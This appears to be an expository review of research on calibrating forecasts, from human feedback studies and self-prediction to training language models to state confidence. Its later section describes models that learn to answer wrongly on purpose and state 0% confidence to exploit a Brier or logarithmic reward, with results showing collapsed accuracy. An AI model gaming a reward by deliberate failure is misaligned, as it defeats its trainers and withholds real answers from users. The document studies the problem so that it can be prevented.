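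Balzer and colleagues tested the conclusion directly in 1992. They asked 133 students to predict how many games major league baseball teams had won. A week later, the students received task information, cognitive information, both, all three parts or no feedback before predicting again. The groups that received task information did better than the group with no feedback, and adding the other parts brought no further gain. Cognitive information alone did not help. The students' ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was did not differ between conditions, so they could not tell which kind had worked.

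Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) got the same result in a follow-up with 323 students, *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*. Showing the feedback as graphs instead of numbers, or adding explanation, made little difference.

People may gain little from cognitive information, which describes how they weigh the cues, because they already know some of it. In an experiment by Brehmer and Qvarnström (1973), 60 students made fictitious medical diagnoses. They could not work out the best weights from experience, but they could report the weights they were using, and their reports closely matched the correlations between the cues and their judgments. Telling such people their own weights adds little unless they also learn the best ones.

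Summaries of past trials can also fail when they don't show which outcome each cue indicates. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Castellan (1972) gave 972 people 300 trials each on tasks where every cue and outcome had two possible values. Some summaries covered all previous trials and others only the last 10 or 20. None of the summaries improved performance, and all except the percentage of correct answers made it worse.

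In *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, Newell, Weston and colleagues (2009) investigated why extra feedback had usually failed to help people learn from two-valued cues but had often helped with numerical ones. In three experiments, they found that extra feedback could also help with two-valued cues if it let people infer which outcome each cue value favoured.

### Training confidence and knowledge separately

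All these experiments measured how accurately people predicted a quantity, and none measured how confident they were. Functional validity information might still improve the probabilities people state, and Stone and Opel point out that the baseball experiments could not have detected this. Their own experiment used a single task to compare feedback about performance with feedback about the subject matter.

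Eighty-four students who knew little about art history saw 100 slides of artworks, each with the names of two periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance. For each slide, they gave the probability that the work came from the later period. Half the slides had been hard for other students in an earlier test, and half had been easy. After 45 minutes of training or an unrelated task, everyone judged 100 new slides.

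Each person in the performance feedback group saw a graph comparing their stated probabilities with how often they had been right. An experimenter spent a few minutes explaining the graph and advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The environmental feedback group had a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, then a practice quiz. Both groups could refer to their notes during the second test.

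| Group | Slides | Overconfidence, before and after (points) | Discrimination, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Environmental feedback | Hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| No feedback | Hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Performance feedback | Easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
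| Environmental feedback | Easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| No feedback | Easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Students who received it rarely gave probabilities of 0% or 100%, which were the most common answers in the other groups and generally the least well calibrated. The lecture improved discrimination but made students more overconfident about the easy slides. They had learned a good deal about art, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel think this was a reasonable mistake, because the lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules and nobody told the students how often the rules would fail.

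The contrast was clearest for the hard slides. On the easy slides, the group without feedback also improved its discrimination, so the lecture group's advantage could have been due to chance. The drop in overconfidence after performance feedback was not reliably larger than the drop without feedback. The average Brier score improved after the lecture for both kinds of slide, so a single score can hide an increase in overconfidence.

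Discrimination here means telling later artworks from earlier ones, which is different from knowing when one's own answer is wrong. Suppose a student always puts the chance that an artwork is from the later period at either 25% or 75%, and is right three times out of four. These forecasts separate the two periods quite well, but the student is 75% sure of every answer, so their confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. The lecture clearly taught students more about art, but the experiment did not test whether it also helped them spot their own errors.

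### When results come late

Delaying feedback by a few seconds can impair some kinds of learning. In *Delayed Feedback Effects on Rule-Based and Information-Integration Category Learning*, Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) had people sort patches into categories by the width and tilt of their stripes, and told them whether they were right either almost at once or up to ten seconds later. When a simple rule about one feature gave the right answer, delay made no difference. When people had to combine width and tilt in a way that is hard to put into words, delay made them less accurate, and more of them used simple rules that did not fit the task.

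Maddox and colleagues concluded that the brain has separate systems for the two kinds of learning, and that one of them needs a result soon after the response. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) questioned this after finding that the effect of the delay disappeared when they changed the image shown during it. The effect also shrank when people who made a mistake learned the correct category, not just that they were wrong. The harm may therefore come partly from what happens during the wait. A delay of this kind should do less harm to someone who can write down a forecast and the reasons for it.

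Longer delays cause a different problem, because people act again before they see the effects of their earlier actions. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1989) studied a game in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery each try to keep enough beer in stock without holding too much. Orders take several weeks of game time to arrive. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from the fifth week on.

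In a beer-ordering game, a single change in customer demand led to large swings in orders and stocks, and teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a good ordering rule. Players whose stocks ran low ordered more beer, saw no improvement, and ordered more again, without fully allowing for the beer already on its way. When it all arrived, they had far too much. Many blamed erratic customers, although demand had changed only once.

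Players in the beer game had to cope with one another's orders as well as with delay, so their results don't isolate the effect of delay. Diehl and Sterman (1995) varied the delay in a single-player stock-control game. Performance fell further below the best achievable level as delays lengthened and as decisions had stronger side effects. People who misread delayed results can be wrong about what caused an outcome even when every outcome is reported to them accurately.

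### When some results never arrive

An employer learns how the people they hire perform but rarely hears about the people they reject. *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) explains how this partial feedback can make a person confident without making them accurate.

Suppose two managers each hire 20 of 100 applicants. The first has a strong pool, in which 80 applicants would do well, and chooses at random, so about 16 of the 20 succeed. The second has a weaker pool, in which only 50 would do well, but judges them skilfully and also finds 16 who succeed. Both managers see that 80% of their hires succeeded. The difference is in the applicants they rejected, whose outcomes neither manager sees. About 64 of the 80 rejected by the first manager would have succeeded, compared with 34 of the 80 rejected by the second.

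The success rate among accepted cases therefore depends on how many good candidates there were and how few the manager had to pick, as well as on the manager's judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth add that acceptance itself can change the result. If the first manager's company trains its recruits, and two of the four who would have failed succeed because of the training, the success rate rises to 90%, even though the manager's choices are still no better than random.

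More experience makes this worse if people judge themselves by their number of successes. After ten such rounds, the first manager will have made 160 good hires and may feel like an expert. To test this, the manager would need to hire some applicants who seemed unsuitable or find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere, and both are costly. Einhorn and Hogarth relied mainly on a mathematical model, together with earlier evidence that people seldom look for cases that could prove them wrong. The model shows how confidence can grow without accuracy, but not how often this happens in any profession.

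A pause in feedback does less harm than feedback from a biased selection of cases. In an experiment by Brehmer and Lindberg (1973), 144 students learned how well a single cue predicted an outcome and showed no sign of forgetting it a week later. But even with complete feedback, people may fail to learn from uncommon cases. Bauer (1972), also in Holzworth's bibliography, found that another 144 students underestimated how informative the rarer of two cues was and overestimated the more common one. People could easily give too little weight to a reliable but rare warning sign.

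### Predicting one's own memory

Most of these experiments asked people to predict external events. Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026), in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, tested whether similar feedback would improve people's predictions about themselves. A JOL, or "judgment of learning", is a prediction of whether one will later remember something. In each of four experiments, participants studied 40 words, estimated their chance of recalling each one, and then took a memory test. They did this three times, with new words each time, and some received feedback after each test.

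People make predictable mistakes in this task. They expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size makes little or no difference. They also hardly raise their predictions for words they know they will study again, although studying again helps a great deal. In the first experiment, its effect size (partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1) was 0.86 for recall but only 0.03 for predictions.

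The first experiment had a final sample of 156 participants. One group saw which words they had remembered, sorted by print size and number of study opportunities. Another saw the same list with their own prediction beside each word, so they could compare how the cues had affected their memory and their predictions. A third saw the average results of earlier participants, with an explanation of the two common mistakes. None of these groups corrected either mistake more than a group without feedback. In a second experiment, combining all this information did not help with the mistake about print size or a similar one about words in alternating capitals.

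In the third experiment, some participants also read about the experiences that might mislead them, such as large words seeming more memorable because they stand out. By the last round, those who had received this "metacognitive" feedback gave somewhat higher predictions for words they would study twice, while the control group did not. This difference was barely statistically significant, with 77 people, and it did not appear in the fourth experiment, with 121 people, where both groups began to take the second study opportunity into account by the last round.

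Misunderstanding the feedback does not seem to explain the failure. In each round of the last two experiments, between 58% and 88% of those asked said correctly that they had remembered more of the words they studied twice. Navarro-Báez and colleagues suggest that people had learned the general fact but did not bring it to mind when they judged individual words. How easy a word felt to learn may have influenced those judgements more. The researchers also acknowledge that the detailed feedback may have been too much to keep in mind.

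Predictions improved somewhat with practice, even without feedback. Every participant took the tests, and over the three rounds they got better at predicting which words they would remember and which they would forget. In the three experiments that varied the number of study opportunities, the mistake about print size also shrank, with or without feedback.

People's predictions about themselves may also be harder to correct by teaching them about particular cues. Navarro-Báez and colleagues note that the cues known to researchers do not explain a considerable part of the match between people's predictions of their own memory and their actual recall. In the lens model, this unexplained match would appear as a high value of *C*. People may be drawing on personal associations with a word, or on how it felt to study it. Feedback about print size and study opportunities cannot help them learn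 which of those private signals to trust.

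## People predicting their own actions

People have little direct control over whether they will remember a word, but a student who predicts that she will hand in an essay on Friday can stay up on Thursday night to finish it. She intends to finish it and would like to think of herself as someone who finishes on time. She also knows more about her plans than anyone else does, which ought to make her forecast better than an outsider's. But her intentions and self-image can bias the forecast, and making it may affect when she finishes.

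### Forecasts of finishing times

The planning fallacy is the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it on 37 psychology students who were near the end of their honours theses. The students' best estimates averaged 34 days, but the 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records took 55.5 days on average. About 30% of the students met their own estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These dates were later, but fewer than half of the students had finished by then.

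Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. The estimates were a much better guide to which students would take longest than to how long any of them would take.

In a second study, 104 students each described a piece of schoolwork and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. On average, they were 74% certain that they would finish the schoolwork by the time they predicted, but only 37% of these projects were done by then. For the other tasks, they were 70% certain and finished 43% on time. Students who were more certain were only slightly more likely to finish on time. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to impress the researchers probably doesn't explain the bias.

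Buehler and colleagues then asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 74% of their thoughts concerned the future, and nearly all of these were about how they would do the work. Only 3% of all their thoughts were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past projects. Kahneman and Tversky had distinguished two ways to make such a forecast. A person can work out the steps of the task, or can look at how long similar tasks took. Almost all the students used the first method.

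### Reminding people of their record

If people overlook their record, reminding them of it might help. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students an hour-long computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. Before predicting their finishing time, one group reported how close to the deadline they had usually finished similar assignments, and the researchers told them to keep this in mind. Another group reported the same thing, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how that could happen. The remaining students answered questions about their past only after making their predictions.

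| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled their record | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled it and connected it to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling when they had usually finished past tasks made no reliable difference to students' predictions. Students who had just reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline still predicted that they would finish much earlier this time. When students connected this record to the current task, the optimistic bias disappeared, but their predictions were no closer to the truth, because more of them were now too late and these balanced the ones that were too early. Similarly, training people to predict outside events often corrected their general level of confidence without helping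 them tell one case from another.

Students in the successful group also had to imagine a less favourable course of events, and Buehler and colleagues could not rule out that this alone would have improved their forecasts, without the record. Copying the record would have made the forecasts too pessimistic, because the students finished this tutorial roughly three to five days before the deadline, rather than the one day in their record. Past behaviour is a good guide only if the earlier tasks were similar and the person remembers them correctly.

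Memory may be a large part of the problem. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* presents a rival explanation, that people underestimate how long a task will take because they remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. According to this paper, correcting those memories is one of the only known ways to make predictions of duration both less biased and more accurate. A written log of start and finish times would therefore be more useful than trying to remember. But poor memory can't be the whole explanation. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected, so they knew they usually ran late.

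### Why past misses are easy to explain away

Suppose a student hands in an essay late because her laptop broke. The laptop now works, so she ignores the delay when she plans her next essay. Then she catches flu, and that essay is late too. Both explanations are true, but her forecasts will stay too optimistic unless she allows for the chance that something else will go wrong.

Buehler and colleagues found signs of this reasoning when they asked students to explain one time they had finished a project later than they expected and one time a friend had done the same. Raters judged the students' reasons for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to the project than their reasons for their friends' delays. In the tutorial experiment, students who finished later than predicted also rated their reasons as more temporary and specific than students who finished on time did. But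 the students who explained their own and a friend's delays chose which ones to describe and may have chosen unusual ones, and those who finished on time in the tutorial experiment may have had more stable lives.

People can also dismiss bad results without reasoning badly about them. Grossman and Owens gave people noisy but unbiased feedback about their scores on a quiz. Participants thought the feedback was unlucky and kept overestimating their own scores, though they did not overestimate other people's. The researchers traced this to participants' overconfidence before the feedback and found no bias in how participants revised their beliefs afterwards. Someone who starts out nearly certain that they did well can reasonably attribute one poor result to bad luck when the feedback is noisy.

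Clear, repeated feedback does not always remove overconfidence either. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) asked competitive bridge players to predict their results before each session and gave them the actual results afterwards. The players knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past performance without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident. The expert players in Keren's earlier study were well calibrated about single contracts, so skill or the type of forecast may matter. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), as described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that tournament chess players remained overconfident despite years of accurate, precise and public feedback.

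### Predicting other people

People often think they are more generous than their peers. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) found that students overestimated both their own generosity and their peers', but their own by much more. Before a charity sale of daffodils, 83% of students said they would buy one, and on average they predicted that 56% of their peers would. Only 43% did. In another experiment, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with a partner or betray them. Beforehand, 84% said they would cooperate, and they predicted that 64% of others would. In the game, 61% cooperated.

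Peers who accurately estimate how many people will buy a daffodil may still be worse than the people themselves at predicting which of them will. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) addresses this with evidence about voting. In one study, 90% of eligible students in a large class said they would vote in a presidential election. Other students, who saw a few facts about each person, such as their interest in the election, predicted that 67% would, and 61% did. In one of the voting studies, peers who had five such facts predicted individuals' voting almost as well as the individuals themselves (correlations of 0.48 and 0.51, respectively), so people's additional knowledge of themselves improved their predictions very little.

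Helzer and Dunning (2012), in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, had students predict their score on an upcoming exam and paired each student with a peer who also predicted that student's score. The students gave more weight to the score they were aiming for, and the peers gave more weight to past achievement. This difference explained why the peers' predictions were less optimistic and more accurate. In a related comparison, participants thought past behaviour was the better guide for predicting someone else, but that their own aspirations would be more useful to someone predicting them.

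People also seem to overlook how much their circumstances will affect them. Balcetis and Dunning described to students a situation in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. Students thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other students to help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. Students overestimated how many others would help in both settings, but they came close to predicting the size of the drop for others, while expecting no drop for themselves.

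But peers are not always more accurate. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 new students to predict when participants in the tutorial experiment would finish. These observers saw each participant's own prediction, along with the participant's plans, past finishing times or both. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the past when explaining their predictions, compared with 2% of the participants. But the observers were no more accurate overall. Their predictions were on average 1.7 days too late, while the participants' were 1.3 days too early. The observers gave more weight to past finishing times, which happened to be too pessimistic a guide for this task.

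Self-knowledge has some advantages too. Dunning notes that people have better access to their own private feelings, such as doubt and anxiety, than others do. The tendency to overrate one's own generosity varies between cultures. At a summer school in Mallorca, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave away many fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as predicted.

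### When a prediction changes behaviour

Steven Sherman (1980) showed that asking people for a prediction can change what they do. In each of three experiments, he asked some participants whether they would agree to a request, and later made the request. He made the same request of other participants without first asking for a prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) report the results in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*.

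| Request | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the US national anthem over the telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity | 4% | 48% | 31% |

People overestimated how often they would volunteer for the charity and underestimated how often they would agree to the two awkward requests. After making a prediction, they behaved more as they had predicted. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". The charity predictions were 17 points higher than the rate at which the same people later volunteered, but 44 points higher than the rate among people who had made no prediction. The corresponding gaps for singing were 2 and 24 points. Without the comparison to people who had made no prediction, the singing predictions would have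 seemed very accurate.

Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, ran an experiment with 60 students the day before a presidential election. Callers asked 32 of them to predict whether they would vote, and all 32 said they would. About 87% of them did, compared with about 62% of the students who had made no prediction. The callers also asked the students who made predictions for the most important reason for voting, which may have contributed to the effect. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

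Later research suggests that the usual effect is much smaller. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for socially desirable behaviour, for easy behaviour and among students. Sherman had suggested that people who make a prediction imagine carrying out the action, which makes them more likely to do it. Others thought that people act on their predictions to avoid the discomfort of falling short of their own standards. Wood and colleagues found little support for either explanation.

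Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) were more sceptical in a commentary on that review. An earlier review by Rodrigues and others, limited to randomised trials of health behaviour, found an average effect of 0.09. Both reviews found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and two large recent trials, on cancer screening and organ donation, found no effect. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the effect may matter more as a source of error in research, particularly in laboratory studies of students, than as a way to improve public health.

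Asking people to predict their behaviour can change it, so a test that asks first and observes afterwards measures how well people's predictions match what they do after being asked. To learn what people do when nobody asks, researchers also need a randomly chosen group that makes no prediction. Comparing the two groups can show whether asking changed the overall rate, but not what any one person would have done otherwise. In the daffodil and voting studies, researchers checked the behaviour of the same students who had made predictions, so the question may have raised the rates of buying and voting. Without the question, the students might have overestimated by even more.

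Changing a forecast does not always change the action. In the tutorial experiment, the students who connected their record to the task predicted finishing about a day and a half later than the others, but their actual finishing times did not reliably differ. Every student made a prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether being asked to predict affected when they finished.

Because people control their own actions, rewarding them for accurate forecasts can also change what they do. A student who gives herself no chance of finishing an essay and doesn't finish it gets a perfect Brier score of zero, as does a student who is certain she will finish and does. If the first student cares more about her score than her essay, she can make her forecast correct by giving up.

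## Models trained to state how confident they are in their answers

Training an AI model to state the probability that its answer is right can create the same incentive to give up on answering correctly. If the training score depends only on how accurate the probability is, a model can earn a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%. The first researchers to try this avoided the problem by recording the model's answers beforehand and training only its confidence. Later methods train answers and confidence together, so the reward must also favour right answers.

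### Early training on recorded answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at the AI company Anthropic to predict whether they could answer a question before attempting it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and checked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". An extra output on the network learned to give the probability of the "I know" label.

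The largest model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864, but its predictions were less reliable on other tasks. On short-story completion, its AUROC was only 0.606, and it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Training on stories, arithmetic and programming as well as trivia raised the short-story AUROC to 0.853. The model's predictions responded sensibly to new information. It gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

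A model could make good predictions of this kind just by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average confidence was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the other got right. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. The models' predictions therefore partly reflected their own knowledge, but the effect was small.

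In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. They sorted arithmetic questions into types, measured how often GPT-3 got each type right, and trained it to give that rate as its confidence for every answer of that type. This method might teach low confidence in even an easy answer such as 10 × 10 = 100, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

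Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction, then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its Brier score was 0.220, better than the 0.341 of a constant forecast chosen from the training data. On multiplication and division it did no better than the constant forecast (0.155 for the model and 0.153 for the constant). Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but fine-tuning was easier through OpenAI's interface.

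### Training answers and confidence together

Damani and colleagues developed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty about that answer, and finally a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. Because the model states its confidence after giving its answer, RLCR trains after-the-fact confidence.

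Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on correctness alone, and a classifier to evaluate that copy's answers.

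| Training | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness alone | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness alone, with separate classifier | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| None | Six other sets | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
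| Correctness alone | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness alone, with separate classifier | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone made the model much more accurate, but its stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy and almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Most of that improvement came from lowering the model's overall confidence, since a model that was right 62% of the time and always said "62%" would score about 0.24. A smaller part came from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

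On the six unfamiliar sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of training on correctness alone but still large. When the model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) later adapted the method in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* so that a model lists several answers in one response, with a confidence for each. If only one answer can be right, training penalises confidences that add up to more than 1.

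The written analysis of uncertainty contributed less to calibration than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Why a right answer has to earn a point

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and the reward consists only of the Brier penalty. If the model tries its best and honestly states 0.6, it loses an average of

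0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24.

If a model is scored only on the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), it can avoid any penalty by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0, so training would favour deliberate failure. Adding a point for each right answer removes this incentive. A model that has a 0.6 chance of success and honestly states 0.6 then earns 0.6 points on average and loses 0.24, for a score of 0.36, while deliberate failure still scores 0. For any chance of success *p*, the honest attempt scores *p*² on average.

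With the logarithmic rule, which adds ln *q* to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, one point is not enough. At *p* = 0.1, an honest attempt is worth

0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.225,

and deliberate failure is again worth 0. With a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer scores 1 + ln 0.1, or about −1.30, and a wrong one about −0.11. The penalty for having doubted a right answer is larger than the point for giving it. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh the point in this way. But doubling the Brier penalty brings the problem back, because *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. Under the logarithmic reward, deliberate failure pays whenever the chance of success is below about 0.65.

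Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models would learn to fail on purpose. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Brier or logarithmic penalty alone, it got at most about three answers in 10,000 right. They then added a point to the reward for each correct answer. The figures below show the model's accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing.

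| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two flawed rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions, as the formulas predict. Sometimes the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one difficult set of mathematics problems, both flawed rewards drove accuracy to almost zero, but on an easier set the doubled Brier penalty did no visible harm. A developer who tested it only on the easier set could have concluded that it was safe. Shrinking the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size prevented the loss of accuracy.

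*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward as RLCR from the needs of different users. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least *t*. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and declining to answer scores 2*t* − 1. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. Averaging these scores over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives the RLCR reward, which is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty, so one stated confidence can serve both cautious and adventurous users.

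Wu and colleagues also tried a more direct method, telling the model the threshold and rewarding it for declining at the right times. But the threshold had little effect on how often the model declined, and the model declined too often even when the threshold was zero.

### Random outcomes and grading errors

Sometimes the outcome that trains a forecast depends partly on luck. Suppose a model states 0.9 for events that happen 70% of the time. Under the Brier score, each event that happens pushes the forecast up with a strength of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and each that doesn't pushes it down with a strength of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The average push is

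0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.8 = −0.4.

70% of the outcomes push the forecast up, which is the wrong direction, but the average push is down. For any forecast *q* and true probability *p*, the average push is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Random outcomes make individual pushes vary more, so training needs more examples, but the average push still moves the forecast towards *p*. Training a model in small steps on thousands of cases can average out the luck, whereas a person may abandon a sound rule after one unlucky result.

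*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a short proof that reinforcement learning can reduce the Brier score of a model that samples one of several options according to the probabilities it assigns them. If the chosen option has probability *p*, the reward is 1 − *p* when it is right and −*p* when it is wrong. The average training step is then exactly half the step that would reduce the Brier score directly. When developers know the right option for every example, the paper recommends scoring all the options instead, because this removes the variation from sampling.

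Some training algorithms break this averaging. One is GRPO, a popular algorithm that Damani and colleagues used in modified form. It takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward for a group of responses to the same question, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, which are partly random. The model's calibration error was 0.29 after training with standard GRPO, but 0.04 or less after training with either of two other algorithms or with GRPO without the division. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed forecasts to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available.

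In these experiments, every forecast in a group was scored against the same outcome. When most of the forecasts are high, they receive similar rewards if the event happens but very different penalties if it does not, because the logarithmic penalty used here rises steeply near 100%. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore weakens the training signal from events that do not happen relative to those that do, and the forecasts drift upwards. In RLCR, each response in a group contains its own answer, which may be right or wrong, so the same distortion need not occur.

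Grading errors do more lasting harm because they move the target. Suppose a grader flips 10% of its verdicts at random. If a model's answers are right 90% of the time, the grader will accept

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of them, and the model will learn to say 0.82. With a true probability of 0.1, it will learn to say 0.18. More data only brings the model closer to these wrong numbers. For any error rate *e*, the learned probability is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. At an error rate of 50% this is always 0.5, and the verdicts contain no information. At lower rates, developers who know *e* can reverse the formula and recover the true probability.

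*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that a classifier that gives a probability to each of several options switched from overconfidence to underconfidence when some of its training labels were wrong. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels wrong, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the wrong labels also affected a later adjustment of the probabilities and there was only one run at each error rate. The switch is hard to see in an overall measure such as expected calibration error, which was 7.0% for the clean models and 6.4% with 10% wrong labels.

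Grading errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, concludes that the known corrections work when error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, but fail when those rates depend on the question. If a grader shares a model's misconception, for example, training will reward the model for being confident in the wrong answers that result. Patterned errors can also change the order of the probabilities the model learns, whereas random errors only shrink the differences between them. Even an ordinary answer key can cause patterned errors. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as right only if it matched the key's wording, so their model learned to predict a match, which is slightly different from being right.

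### Does discrimination improve?

Comparisons published in 2026 all show that RLCR reduces calibration error, but their results conflict on its other effects. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics. Each pair of figures below gives the result for training on correctness alone, then for RLCR.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | AUROC on unfamiliar subjects |
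|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

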